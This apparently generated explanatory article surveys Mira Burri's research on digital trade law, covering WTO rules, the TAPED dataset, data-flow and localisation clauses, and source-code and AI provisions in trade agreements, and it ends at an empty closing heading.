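# Mira Burri on digital trade law and international AI governance

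## Who is Mira Burri, and why does she study data through trade law?

Mira Burri is professor of international economic and internet law at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland. She studies digital trade law, the international rules for online commerce and for moving data between countries. Trade treaties used to deal mainly with tariffs and quotas. Since about 2000, governments have also used them to set rules for data and software, and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI). She examines how this change came about and how much freedom the rules leave states to regulate at home.

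She reached the subject through media law. Her University of Lucerne staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Mira Burri*, lists a law degree from Sofia, a doctoral thesis on EU competition law in communications markets and many articles on trade and culture. The culture articles influenced her later work on data, in which she uses the old dispute over film and television as a model for why governments cannot agree.

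According to *Curriculum Vitae Mira Burri*, Burri led a project on digital technologies and trade governance at the World Trade Institute of the University of Bern from 2011 to 2016. She then moved to Lucerne as a senior lecturer and has held a full chair there since March 2024. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded her project "The Governance of Big Data in Trade Agreements" from May 2017 to August 2021. In those years she and Rodrigo Polanco introduced TAPED, the Lucerne dataset that codes the digital clauses of trade agreements. The European Research Council then granted about €1.6 million for "Trade Law 4.0", which began in September 2021 and has an end date of August 2026. In her shorthand, "trade 2.0" was the sale of ordinary goods and services online, and "trade 4.0" is an economy that runs on data.

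### How a trade treaty binds a state

The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) set the basic trade rules for most countries. The WTO began work in January 1995 and had 164 members by 2017. Its main agreements are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for goods, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) and a third on intellectual property. They ban two kinds of discrimination. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a member may not treat one foreign country's products better than another's, and under national treatment, it may not treat its own products better than foreign ones.

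Most large trading powers, including the EU and the United States, do not let private companies enforce these rules in their domestic courts. Governments enforce them against each other. One member complains about another's law, and a panel of adjudicators decides the case. If the complaint succeeds, the other member has to withdraw or amend the law. Until it does, the winner can seek compensation or retaliate by suspending trade concessions of its own. A parliament can still pass a law that breaks the rules, but its country may face these consequences. Because of this enforcement system, Burri (2017), in *The Governance of Data and Data Flows in Trade Agreements*, classes WTO law as relatively "hard" international law.

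That description is now dated because the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. Burri (2023), in *The Impact of Digitalization on Global Trade Law*, still credits the system with clarifying digital trade law, but now adds "despite the current crisis".

Governments also sign treaties outside the WTO. A preferential trade agreement (PTA), usually a free trade agreement, is a trade treaty between two or more countries that goes beyond WTO rules. A digital economy agreement (DEA) is a newer type of treaty that covers only digital matters. Governments negotiate it separately, even if they later attach it to a PTA.

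### Why moving data can count as trade

For a long time most services looked untradable, because the provider and the customer had to meet. Burri gives hairdressing as the textbook example. The internet removed that obstacle for much legal, engineering, financial and computing work. Suppose a German bank hires a firm in India to process its payment records. The bank is importing a service, and the firm can deliver it only if the records can be sent to India and the results sent back. A German law that kept the records inside the country would end this trade, just as an import ban would. Legal requirements to store or process data inside a country are called data localisation.

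Here, the firm delivers the service through the data flow. Burri leaves open whether lawyers should classify such a flow separately or as part of the service it carries.

Under GATS, a member must provide market access (no quotas or similar limits) and national treatment only in the sectors it lists in its schedule of commitments. Computer services were a young sector during the Uruguay Round, the 1986 to 1994 negotiations that created the WTO, and few governments had domestic rules to defend, so many made broad commitments. Burri cites a count of 76 countries with commitments on data processing. The EU listed data processing without limits on cross-border supply.

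She concludes from this that if a search engine is a data processing service, an EU measure that discriminates against foreign search engines may breach GATS, and so may localisation rules in any sector that the EU has opened. No WTO panel had tested that reading when she wrote, so it remains an interpretation of the texts, though a plausible one.

Nor does a breach settle the case. Article XIV of GATS lets a member keep a measure that would otherwise be illegal, provided that it passes several tests:

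- The measure has to serve an aim on a fixed list, which includes public morals and compliance with privacy law.
- It has to be necessary for that aim, and it fails if a less trade-restrictive alternative is reasonably available.
- The member may not apply it in an arbitrary way or use it as disguised protectionism.

By 2017, only one measure had passed every test under this article or its GATT counterpart, in a dispute over American restrictions on shrimp imports.

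Drawing on a study by Kristina Irion, Svetlana Yakovleva and Mariya Bartl, Burri applies the tests to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. The EU meets the first test because privacy is on the list of aims, but the later ones are harder to meet. A complaining country could point to states that protect privacy with lighter rules. It could also argue that the EU has been inconsistent in deciding which countries protect data well enough to receive it. The case is hypothetical, but it shows why a trade lawyer would read a privacy statute. A law that the EU regards as protecting a fundamental right could be challenged before a trade panel as a barrier to services.

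Governments anticipated this collision decades ago. In the 1980s the United States and Japan tried to write the free flow of information into trade agreements, but their partners mostly refused to give up their freedom to regulate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, offered non-binding privacy guidelines instead. Since then the volume of data has grown enormously, and Burri describes a shift from older internet controls that kept foreign information out of a country to newer ones that keep a country's data in.

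### The argument that WTO law failed to adapt

As early as 1998, the WTO's members launched a Work Programme on Electronic Commerce to examine the rules on goods, services, intellectual property and development, and to adjust them if needed. Burri writes that it produced no results in two decades. Members also first promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but they did not manage to make even that temporary promise permanent.

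One question they left open is whether a digital product is a good or a service. If it is a good, the stricter GATT applies, but if it is a service, someone still has to decide which kind. Burri uses online games as her example. A game could count as a computer service, a telecommunications service, entertainment or an audiovisual service, and a government's obligations to foreign suppliers depend on which category applies. Many members opened their computer services, but almost none opened audiovisual services, because the EU, led by France, had fought the United States during the Uruguay Round to keep culture out of the trade rules.

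So a government that wants more freedom to regulate a digital platform has a good reason to classify it as an audiovisual service. Burri reports that the EU and other members have often argued for this classification, and the official list of service sectors, which dates from 1991, is open to that reading.

WTO adjudicators closed some of the gaps. *US–Gambling*, decided in 2004 and on appeal in 2005, concerned an American ban on online betting. The panel and the Appellate Body applied GATS to electronic delivery without hesitation. They found that the United States had opened its gambling sector, perhaps without meaning to, and they treated a ban on a whole means of delivery as a quota of zero. The United States could invoke public morals in its defence, but it lost at the last step because one of its statutes appeared to let domestic firms take remote bets on horse races.

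*China–Audiovisual Products* (2009) concerned Chinese limits on foreign companies importing and distributing publications, films and recordings. The Appellate Body held that a promise to open "distribution" covers online as well as physical delivery, unless otherwise stated in the schedule. It also suggested distinguishing goods from services by whether they are physically tangible.

Burri asks whether adaptation through disputes has been enough, and her answer is "a clear 'no'", though one could say that law ought to develop this way. She takes seriously the American judge Frank Easterbrook's 1996 argument that law need not change with every invention. The WTO's bans on discrimination do not depend on any technology, and they might even work better than tailored rules, which lawmakers often adopt under pressure from vested interests.

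She gives two reasons. The first is that case law is patchy, because adjudicators decide only the disputes that governments bring, and the classification problem remained after both rulings. The second is that the hardest questions are political. Members disagree about culture, privacy and human rights, and in her words "judicial transplants cannot replace political consensus".

The point about patchiness is more convincing than the point about politics. National treatment under GATS covers only the sectors that a member has listed, so a technology-neutral principle does little for a foreign supplier until somebody decides which sector its service belongs to. The point about politics is true, but less clearly a failing of the WTO. If the United States and the European Union disagree about privacy, they will disagree in any forum, and a treaty among like-minded countries would leave that disagreement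 unresolved.

The WTO did adapt in one area, and Burri gives it full credit. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, members promised zero tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and similar products. By 2017 the agreement had 82 participants, who accounted for more than 95 per cent of world trade in these products, and in 2015 over fifty members extended it to another 201 product lines. But it covers only tariffs, its product list is based on a classification from 1989, and new devices are not added automatically.

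Governments that wanted rules for data negotiated them outside the WTO, in preferential trade agreements (PTAs). The United States led with a series of PTAs from 2002 onwards, whose e-commerce chapters settled, among the signatories, several questions the WTO had left unresolved. These chapters permanently banned customs duties on digital products and gave digital products the same treatment online and offline. The agreement with South Korea, signed in 2007, also addressed data flows directly, though only with a promise to "endeavor to refrain" from unnecessary barriers.

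### From the 2012 volume to the 2023 article

The argument took about a decade to reach this form. It began as a question in *Trade Governance in the Digital Age* (2012), a book that grew out of a 2010 conference in Bern. Burri and her co-editor Thomas Cottier, who had been one of Switzerland's negotiators in the Uruguay Round, ask whether WTO law is flexible and resilient enough to cope with digital trade. They report that their contributors gave different answers but agreed that swift responses were badly needed. Burri and Cottier wrote the introduction together, and Burri alone wrote chapter 16, which treats the global digital divide as a problem of access to content.

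Burri takes a clear position in her 2017 article in the *UC Davis Law Review*. Its subtitle refers to "the pitfalls of legal adaptation", and in a section heading she calls the WTO a "failed legal adaptation". The article is also wider in scope. Burri argues that trade rules matter for data because they govern goods, services and intellectual property that cross borders, can require changes in domestic law, for example on the liability of internet intermediaries, and can limit what regulators may do at home. She then turns from the WTO to American preferential trade agreements. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a Pacific Rim treaty that the United States had by then abandoned, struck her as the most advanced model so far.

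By 2021 PTAs had become Burri's main evidence. *Big Data and Global Trade Law*, which she edited alone, brings together lawyers, economists and political scientists to ask which models of data governance are available and workable in trade law. She wrote the introduction and chapter 1, *Data Flows and Global Trade Law* (Burri, 2021), which traces the rules on data flows through two decades of PTAs, using a dataset that by then covered more than 340 agreements.

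The tone is also sharper. Burri's *Introduction* describes WTO rules as "still in their state of 1994" and trade law as "grounded at 1.0". Taken literally, these descriptions are too strong, given the Information Technology Agreement and its 2015 extension. Her 2017 and 2023 articles both acknowledge this exception.

The book's chapters on AI are by Anupam Chander, who wrote about trade, and by Svetlana Yakovleva and Joris van Hoboken, who wrote about data protection. In her own introduction, Burri discusses AI chiefly as a reason why data flows matter, since developers need data to build it. Thomas Burri of the University of St. Gallen, not Mira Burri, wrote the article "International Law and Artificial Intelligence" in the *German Yearbook of International Law*. David Collins and Michael Geist edited the *Research Handbook on Digital Trade* (2023), to which Mira Burri contributed a chapter.

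In the 2023 article, published in the *German Law Journal*, Burri offers a theory of why the WTO's way of adapting fell short. She observes that lawyers often apply an old rule to a new thing, and that courts or legislators sometimes adjust the rule a little. But a few technologies disrupt so much of society that lawmakers may have to rethink the rules altogether, and she counts digitalisation among them. She calls it a general purpose technology, one with many uses and many side effects across the economy, and compares it with the printing press. Nobody can predict where the effects of such a technology will appear, which is a problem for treaties that rely on fixed lists of products and sectors.

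Burri still thinks the WTO would be the best place to make these rules, because nearly every country belongs to it and the data economy is global. But she finds it "somewhat stuck", and she describes preferential trade agreements as "regulatory laboratories" that have meanwhile tested rules on data flows, privacy and consumer protection, though in a fragmented way. She also leaves open whether trade negotiators should be making these rules at all, since they work from the top down and largely out of public view.

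## What do trade agreements say about data, and how do the US, EU and Chinese approaches differ?

Burri's evidence about preferential trade agreements (PTAs) comes mostly from TAPED, the dataset that Burri and Polanco (2020) introduced in *Digital Trade Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements*. About half of the PTAs in it have provisions on digital trade, but few contain a firm promise to let data cross borders. The United States, the EU and China have attached very different exceptions to that promise, and these exceptions largely determine how a state may still regulate data at home.

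### How TAPED works

Burri's team collects PTAs concluded since 2000 and searches each one for anything that could affect digital trade, including clauses in the chapters on services, customs or intellectual property. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller (2025) set out the rules in *TAPED Codebook*. The dataset excludes non-binding agreements, such as the EU's "digital partnerships", and agreements with no preferential trade component. It keeps treaties that governments have since ended or replaced, of which there were 43 by September 2025.

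The coders ask the same questions about every treaty, such as whether its digital chapter bans data localisation. For most questions, they enter 0 if the treaty has no such clause, 1 if the clause is soft and 2 if it is binding. A clause is usually binding if it says "shall" and soft if it says "recognize the importance" or "promote". "Shall endeavour" is also soft, because it only commits a government to try. The 2007 promise between the United States and South Korea to "endeavor to refrain" from barriers to data flows therefore scores 1.

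The coders record separately whether a party can bring a dispute over the digital chapter, so a score of 2 means the parties have accepted a duty that may or may not be enforceable.

According to *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024), the dataset began with 90 coded items. By September 2025 it had 130, because negotiators had moved into new subjects such as digital identity. In *Updated TAPED Dataset Published Today!*, the University of Lucerne reported that the number of agreements had also risen, from 384 in November 2022 to 430 in the next version, partly because the team added older treaties it had previously missed. The team also merged the intermediate category of "mixed" obligations into the soft one. Figures from the 2020 article are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones.

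The counts below come from Burri and colleagues' 2024 article, Burri (2025) in *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law*, and the codebook.

| End of period | PTAs recorded since 2000 | With digital trade provisions | With a digital trade chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 432 | 214 | 122 |
| November 2024 | 465 | 231 | 135 |
| September 2025 | 477 | 247 | 149 |

In *Digital Economy Agreements*, Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer (2025) give a slightly lower count of 142 PTAs with digital trade chapters, coded for January 2000 to September 2025. The codebook's totals may be higher because they include treaties whose text was not yet public and which the team could not code. Developing countries agreed most of the chapters, but the least developed countries took part in far fewer. On the *TAPED* web page, Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller give the total for the September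 2026 version only as "more than 467".

Clauses on data itself are much rarer than digital trade chapters. By November 2023, only 49 of the 432 agreements had a clause on the free movement of data, and 30 of those clauses were binding. Only 32 agreements banned or limited data localisation, 30 of them in binding terms. Both kinds of clause have become more common. From 2000 to 2019, 30 of 383 agreements had a data-flow clause, and 14 of those clauses were binding. From January 2020 to November 2023, 19 of 49 agreements had one, and 16 were binding.

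These figures describe treaty texts, and a treaty between two small economies counts as much as one among fifteen states. TAPED does not record whether a government has changed its laws or obeys the clause, and it cannot show whether trade grew afterwards. To measure trade effects, economists have to combine it with other data, as *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, attempts to do. Even a correlation would be hard to interpret, since countries that already trade heavily in digital services have more reason to sign these clauses.

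### The parts of a data-flow clause

Discussions of data rules in trade agreements usually start with the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), because many later treaties copied its clauses. Eleven Pacific Rim countries signed it in 2018, after the United States left the original Trans-Pacific Partnership. They kept an e-commerce chapter that American negotiators had largely shaped.

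The main duty, in Article 14.11, is that each party must let a covered business send data abroad electronically, including personal data, when the business needs the transfer for its work. Article 14.13 bans data localisation, so a government may not make a company use or place computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. The two rules overlap, but a country that made companies keep a copy of their data at home, while letting them send the data abroad too, could breach Article 14.13 without breaching Article 14.11.

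Both articles have a public-policy exception. A government may depart from the rule to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective" if it meets these conditions:

- The measure does not discriminate in an arbitrary or unjustifiable way.
- It is not a disguised restriction on trade.
- It restricts no more than the objective requires.

Burri compares this with Article XIV of the WTO's services agreement, GATS, which has similar tests but a fixed list of permitted aims. The CPTPP has no list, so a government can invoke an aim that nobody had thought of when GATS was signed in 1994. She doubts that this is purely a gain, because without examples governments are also unsure what the phrase protects. The Waitangi Tribunal, a New Zealand body that hears Māori claims against the state, raised a similar concern in 2021, when it found that the CPTPP could restrict future measures to protect Māori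 interests in data governance. New Zealand's later agreements contain a specific exception for indigenous people.

The CPTPP chapter also excludes government procurement and any information that a government holds or that someone processes on its behalf.

### A patient-data order under four treaties

Suppose a country orders its hospitals to keep all patient records on servers inside its borders to protect privacy. Privacy is one of several reasons Maciel (2026) lists in *Data and Digital Trade Law* for why governments regulate data in ways that affect trade. Others include cybersecurity, law enforcement and industrial policy. A foreign cloud company that stores records abroad for private hospitals loses its contracts, and its government complains. Burri noted in 2025 that no tribunal had yet ruled on the exceptions in these digital chapters, so the outcomes below are interpretations of the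 text.

Under the CPTPP, the order is probably safe for public hospitals, because the state holds their records or has someone process them on its behalf. For private hospitals, the order is plainly localisation, so the country needs the exception. Protecting patients is a legitimate aim, and if the order treats domestic and foreign companies alike, the country also has a good answer to a charge of discrimination. The last condition is harder to meet, because the complaining government would argue that encryption, or a rule allowing storage only in countries with strong privacy laws, would protect patients just as well. An order limited to the most sensitive records would have a better chance.

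The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), also signed in 2018, is stricter. Its data-flow exception requires the measure to be "necessary". A footnote also rules out measures that treat transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and thereby put the other side's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The hospital order comes close to being such a measure.

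The USMCA's ban on localisation, Article 19.12, has no public-policy exception of its own, so the country would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, which incorporate parts of GATS Article XIV. Those exceptions cover health and privacy, but governments have rarely passed the tests attached to them. Of the four treaties, the USMCA leaves the least room for the order. It does recognise principles of data protection, such as limits on what companies collect and for what purpose, and Burri thinks these may go further than American domestic law.

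The EU was late to make binding promises on data flows. In its deals with Japan and Mexico, it at first agreed only to reassess the question within three years. It made its first clear commitment in its post-Brexit agreement with the United Kingdom, and agreements with New Zealand and Chile followed. These treaties ban localisation but let each party adopt the safeguards "it deems appropriate" for personal data, including rules on sending the data abroad. Because patient records are personal data, the country could defend its order as a privacy safeguard, and it would have a strong argument that it need not prove a milder rule would fail.

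The order would be more open to challenge if it also covered anonymised records, because these are no longer personal data and the country would need the ordinary public-policy exception. Burri (2021), in *Interfacing Privacy and Trade*, explains that the line between personal and anonymised data is hard to draw because companies can rarely anonymise user data completely, and analysts can often re-identify people by combining datasets. If so, more data counts as personal than it first appears, and the EU's privacy safeguard covers more than its wording suggests.

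The EU has been specifying which aims other than privacy the exception covers. Examples in its 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore include online safety, cybersecurity, "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and protection against disinformation. Burri calls the agreement's text the most detailed of its kind so far.

China has been more cautious. By late 2023 it had negotiated e-commerce chapters in at least nine PTAs, but Burri and colleagues found commitments on data flows in only three. One is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a 2020 agreement between China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

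RCEP's data-flow duty and localisation ban resemble those of the CPTPP, but its exceptions are far wider. Under Article 12.15, a party may restrict data flows when it "considers" this necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, and a footnote lets that party decide what is necessary. Other parties may not dispute a measure that a party considers necessary for its essential security. The whole chapter is also outside the treaty's dispute settlement procedure. The hospital order would almost certainly survive, because a foreign government could do little more than ask for consultations.

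TAPED nevertheless codes the RCEP clause as binding, as it does the clause in the EU–New Zealand agreement. Both scores follow the codebook's rules, but an exporter could not rely on the two clauses equally.

China applied to join the CPTPP in September 2021. Joining would mean accepting that treaty's tighter conditions, which Burri and colleagues write would radically change Chinese treaty policy. They think admission is unlikely because of political friction with key members and the differences between CPTPP commitments and China's own rules.

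### Privacy against free data flows

Burri traces the conflict to the separate development, after the Second World War, of privacy law, which protects individuals, and trade law, which helps goods, services and capital cross borders. Her 2021 article describes how satellites and computers brought the two into contact from the late 1970s. Big data then weakened the usual tools of privacy law, such as user consent and the principle that companies should collect as little data as possible.

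The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, whereas the United States protects privacy less strictly. Officials have tried to reconcile the two approaches with schemes in which American companies certify their own compliance with European standards. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two of these schemes, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020.

Burri (2023) asks in the subtitle of *Cross-border data flows and privacy in global trade law* whether trade has "trumped" data protection, and she compares how free trade agreements try to reconcile the two. Her 2025 article suggests that the answer depends on the treaty. The CPTPP requires every party to have a legal framework for protecting personal information but sets no minimum standard, so a law that only enforces companies' voluntary promises is enough. In her reading, this can amount to putting trade ahead of privacy.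 She considers the EU the only party that has built proper safeguards into its agreements. By November 2024, 158 preferential trade agreements had a clause on data protection, but only 59 of those clauses were binding.

Burri argues that data localisation can protect citizens' freedoms, as in the EU, or help a government to censor them, so she does not support it in all cases. The hospital order, for example, keeps records away from foreign companies but may also make them easier for the country's own police to obtain.

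Some countries operate under both systems. Japan belongs to the CPTPP and promotes an American-led scheme for certifying companies that transfer data across borders. The EU has also formally recognised Japan's data protection as adequate. To keep that status, Japan does not let companies use the American-led scheme to pass EU citizens' data on to other countries.

In *Privacy and/or Trade* (2023), Chander and Schwartz argue that governments apply the test for permitting data transfers unevenly, and that this threatens a global internet open to companies from poorer countries. They propose a Global Agreement on Privacy. Privacy experts from outside the trade system would write the standards, and the trade system would enforce them. Kristina Irion, Margot Kaminski and Svetlana Yakovleva replied the same year that data privacy should stay out of trade law.

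Burri reports both positions and thinks neither is likely to prevail under current geopolitics, so she expects the rules to remain fragmented. Her doubts about the global agreement seem justified, because it would require the EU and the United States to agree on minimum standards, which they have failed to do since the 1980s. If the agreement relied on the WTO for enforcement, it would also depend on the WTO's weakened dispute system. Still, a common standard would bring countries' privacy laws closer together, while an exception only lets each country keep its own.

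Other critics object to the data-flow clauses themselves. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, argues that they can endanger privacy policy and could also affect tax and AI policy. The hospital example suggests that this criticism applies well to the USMCA, less well to the EU's treaties when personal data is involved, and hardly at all to RCEP.

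### The American retreat and the new deals

The United States had promoted the strictest clauses but stopped doing so under President Biden. On 24 October 2023 it withdrew its proposals on data flows, data localisation and source code from the e-commerce talks among a group of WTO members. The US Trade Representative's office said it wanted to examine whether such provisions might "prejudice or hinder" domestic policy. That December Katherine Tai, then the Trade Representative, called certain digital trade provisions, including those on source code, "policy suicide". The USMCA remained in force, so the change affected what the United States would agree to in future.

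In her 2025 article on human rights, Burri writes that the United States has "definitively" given up its role as the main promoter of digital trade rules and that Singapore has taken the lead. "Definitively" now looks too strong, because on 26 October 2025 the second Trump administration signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that contain digital provisions. Burri and her co-authors soon described a renewed American digital trade agenda, but they also point out that the two deals cover only a limited selection of issues and in no way resemble the USMCA's digital chapter.

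More agreements of this type followed, and the full texts of nine were public by March 2026. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, quotes a clause that appears in some form in all nine. It bars the partner country from imposing digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact". *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), by the American technology industry association CCIA, groups the digital clauses in the new deals by type of trade barrier, including restrictions on data flows, source code disclosure and forced payments for digital news.

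The tax clause restrains only the partner country and protects only American companies, whereas the older American model also binds the United States. The data-flow duties in the USMCA, for example, apply to all three member countries.

Burri and colleagues expected the renegotiation of the USMCA, due in 2026, to clarify the American position on digital trade. At the time, they saw no sign that the US would take up the digital-only agreements that Singapore and others now favour.

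## Can a trade agreement stop a government from regulating AI?

A trade agreement cannot stop a parliament from passing an AI law, but parts of that law can breach the agreement. Clauses that mention AI by name restrict governments very little, while source-code clauses restrict them more. Governments wrote source-code clauses to stop forced technology transfer, but these can also hinder regulators who want to inspect an AI system.

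### What a source-code clause forbids

Source code is the program text that programmers write. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP bars a government from demanding access to the source code of foreign-owned software as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using it. Burri explains in her human rights article in Trade, Law and Development (2025) that the clause protects software companies from having to hand over technology in return for market access, a practice they often associated with China.

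The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Companies can still agree by contract to disclose their code, and a government can order a company to change its code to comply with the law.

The CPTPP clause does not mention algorithms, so a regulator could argue that a company must disclose its method even if it keeps the code secret. The USMCA's version, Article 19.16, also protects an algorithm expressed in the source code, and the treaty defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result. A company could therefore argue that the USMCA protects its method too.

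Neither clause fits machine learning well. A trained model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and its weights, the numerical values that training produces, but the clauses don't mention either. A company could argue that the weights are part of its protected software, and a regulator could answer that nobody wrote them as source code.

### An AI hiring tool under four treaties

Suppose a regulator wants to examine the code of a foreign company's AI hiring tool before the tool goes on sale, to check whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. The company refuses, and its government complains. As with the hospital order, the outcomes below are interpretations of the treaty texts.

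Under the CPTPP, the regulator is in a weak position if the tool is mass-market software, because Article 14.17 forbids making access to source code a condition of sale and has no exception for regulators. The country could invoke the treaty's general exceptions, which borrow from GATS Article XIV, and argue that it needs the code to enforce its anti-discrimination law. The other side would answer that the regulator could submit matched test applications and compare the scores without seeing any code.

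The regulator would have a better case if a developer had built the tool for a single employer, because the tool would not be mass-market software. The regulator could also wait until the tool was on sale and demand the code during a discrimination investigation. Access to the code would then not be a condition of sale, although the company might argue that it was still a condition of use.

The USMCA has a broader ban but gives regulators a stronger defence. Its source-code article allows a regulatory body or court to require a company to make code or algorithms available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. An examination of one hiring tool seems to qualify. A law that required every supplier to file its code in advance might not, because the word "specific" suggests a particular case. The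 exception also covers only regulators and courts, so a law that gave independent auditors direct access would be harder to defend.

The EU–Singapore agreement of 2025 also has a source-code clause, in Article 11. Burri and colleagues single out the EU's efforts to keep room to regulate source code as well as data flows. For example, the source-code article in the EU's earlier agreement with the United Kingdom does not stop courts, competition authorities or online safety regulators from demanding source code. It also applies the treaty's general exceptions to certification procedures, the closest equivalent to a check before sale.

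The EU–Singapore agreement also incorporates the general exceptions from the two sides' existing free trade agreement. The regulator would probably have a reasonable defence, especially if the inspection were part of a certification scheme that applied equally to domestic tools. It would still have to meet the conditions of whichever exception it used.

DEPA has no source-code clause, so the inspection would not breach it on that ground. This helps few regulators. DEPA's three founders, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, all belong to the CPTPP and must follow its source-code rules with each other. South Korea is outside the CPTPP, but its separate digital agreement with Singapore has a source-code clause. DEPA also bars governments from demanding proprietary information about cryptography as a condition of market access, which would matter if the regulator wanted to see how the tool encrypts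 applicants' data.

### Trade secrets against audits

The case for these clauses is strongest when a government has an interest in a domestic competitor. Source code can be a company's most valuable secret, and if an official leaks it to a rival, no court can make it secret again. Without a treaty rule, the company may have to either disclose its code or give up the market. The government can promise confidentiality, but that helps only if the company trusts that government.

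Burri objects that the bans are broad and the exceptions "comparatively narrow". Her Trade, Law and Development article lists equality, privacy and consumer protection among the legitimate reasons for access that the exceptions fail to cover. This criticism fits the CPTPP well but is less convincing for the USMCA, whose exception for regulators and courts is not tied to any particular aim.

Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, raised a similar concern in a 2021 study for the German consumer federation vzbv. She argued that the source-code clause the EU was then supporting in the WTO talks could restrict the EU's own freedom to regulate AI. Katherine Tai, who made the "policy suicide" remark about such clauses, represented the United States, which was negotiating opposite the EU and had done more than any other country to spread them.

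Burri also cites a development objection from Bhavya Agarwal and Neha Mishra, who argue that poorer countries need access to basic technology to build competitive digital economies. Digital trade agreements contain no commitments to transfer technology, and a source-code clause removes one way to demand it. Software exporters would say that is the clause's purpose.

Much of the dispute over audits depends on whether a regulator needs to see the code. Testing the hiring tool with matched applications would often be more informative than reading its code, because the bias may come from the training data. But tests may not explain why the tool fails, or detect a program written to behave differently during tests. The USMCA's approach seems the better compromise, since it protects code by default but lets an investigator see it when there is a specific reason.

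### Exceptions and the "right to regulate"

Burri and Kholofelo Kugler studied the wider problem in *Regulatory Autonomy in Digital Trade Agreements* (2024). The tools they compare include:

- carve-outs, which remove a subject such as government procurement from the treaty
- exceptions, which excuse a measure that would otherwise be a breach
- transition periods, which postpone an obligation
- clauses that affirm a "right to regulate"

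Treaties can also contain review clauses, which let the parties reconsider a rule later, and special treatment for developing countries.

Burri and Kugler doubt the legal value of the last item on the list, however broad it sounds. In the EU–New Zealand agreement, for example, the parties "reaffirm" their right to regulate for legitimate aims such as safety, consumer protection and privacy. But states already have that right and, unlike an exception, the clause does not permit a measure that serves one of these aims but breaches another article. A tribunal might use the clause to help interpret an ambiguous obligation, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on it alone.

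Burri is less cautious in her human rights article, where she calls the same New Zealand clause a "broad carve-out" and lists it among the ways the EU keeps "ample regulatory leeway". The earlier doubts seem better founded. The distinction matters most for the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, adopted in 2024, which affirms a right to regulate but has no general or security exception. Burri and colleagues cite Franziska Sucker's warning that this may leave African governments little room to support young digital industries.

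The footnote in the EU–Singapore agreement is more useful to a regulator because it includes trustworthy AI among the aims for which a government may limit data flows. The EU–Korea text, on which negotiations ended in March 2025, has a similar footnote. Both lists of aims are open-ended and refer to the evolving nature of digital technologies, so a government could also invoke an AI risk that nobody foresaw in 2025.

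Suppose a country barred companies from sending applicants' video interviews abroad to train hiring tools. It could now name trustworthy AI as its aim without having to show that the aim was legitimate, but it would still have to show that the ban was neither arbitrary nor stricter than necessary. The footnote applies only to the article on data flows, so it would not by itself justify a demand for source code.

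### What the AI clauses ask for

Burri and colleagues compare ten digital economy agreements (DEAs), of which seven have a clause on AI and nine have one on source code.

| Agreement | Source-code clause | AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| US–Japan (2019) | Yes | No |
| DEPA (2020) | No | Yes |
| Australia–Singapore (2020) | Yes | Yes |
| UK–Singapore (2022) | Yes | Yes |
| Korea–Singapore (2022) | Yes | Yes |
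| UK–Ukraine (2023) | Yes | Yes |
| African Continental Free Trade Area protocol (2024) | Yes | Yes, together with other emerging technologies |
| EU–Singapore (2025) | Yes | No, but AI is a named area of cooperation |
| EU–Korea (concluded 2025) | Yes | No |
| EFTA–Singapore (2025) | Yes | Yes |

EFTA is the European Free Trade Association of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The CPTPP and USMCA have no AI clause.

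Article 8.2 of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) was the first AI provision in a trade agreement. The parties agree to promote ethical and governance frameworks for the "trusted, safe, and responsible use" of AI. When adopting these frameworks, they are to try to follow internationally recognised principles, including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. Another party would have trouble proving a breach even if a government did nothing about AI, though that government would struggle to claim it had honoured the spirit of the clause.

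Li and Tanita (2025), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, compare the wording of DEPA and four later agreements. The AI provisions are only about 150 to 350 words long, and none of the five agreements defines AI. The Australia–Singapore agreement added provisions on sharing information and cooperating on commercial uses of AI, and the Korea–Singapore agreement copied its opening statement recognizing AI's importance word for word.

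The UK–Singapore clause is the most detailed. It encourages the two governments to take a risk-based approach to regulation and to cooperate on unintended bias, algorithmic transparency and industry-led technical standards. A regulator examining the hiring tool could use this cooperation to ask the other country's regulator what tests it had run. But cooperation on transparency does not override the ban in the agreement's source-code clause.

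The AI clauses are soft mainly because governments have not yet settled what they want to promise. Burri and colleagues say the clauses put a new issue on the treaty agenda before it is ready for binding rules, which the trade scholar Robert Wolfe calls "issue-labelling". This caution is sensible, since a binding definition of high-risk AI written in 2020, when DEPA was signed, would have predated ChatGPT by two years. But the result is lopsided, because most of these agreements make the protection of code binding and leave the promise to make AI fair non-binding.

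### Do these provisions increase trade, and who writes them?

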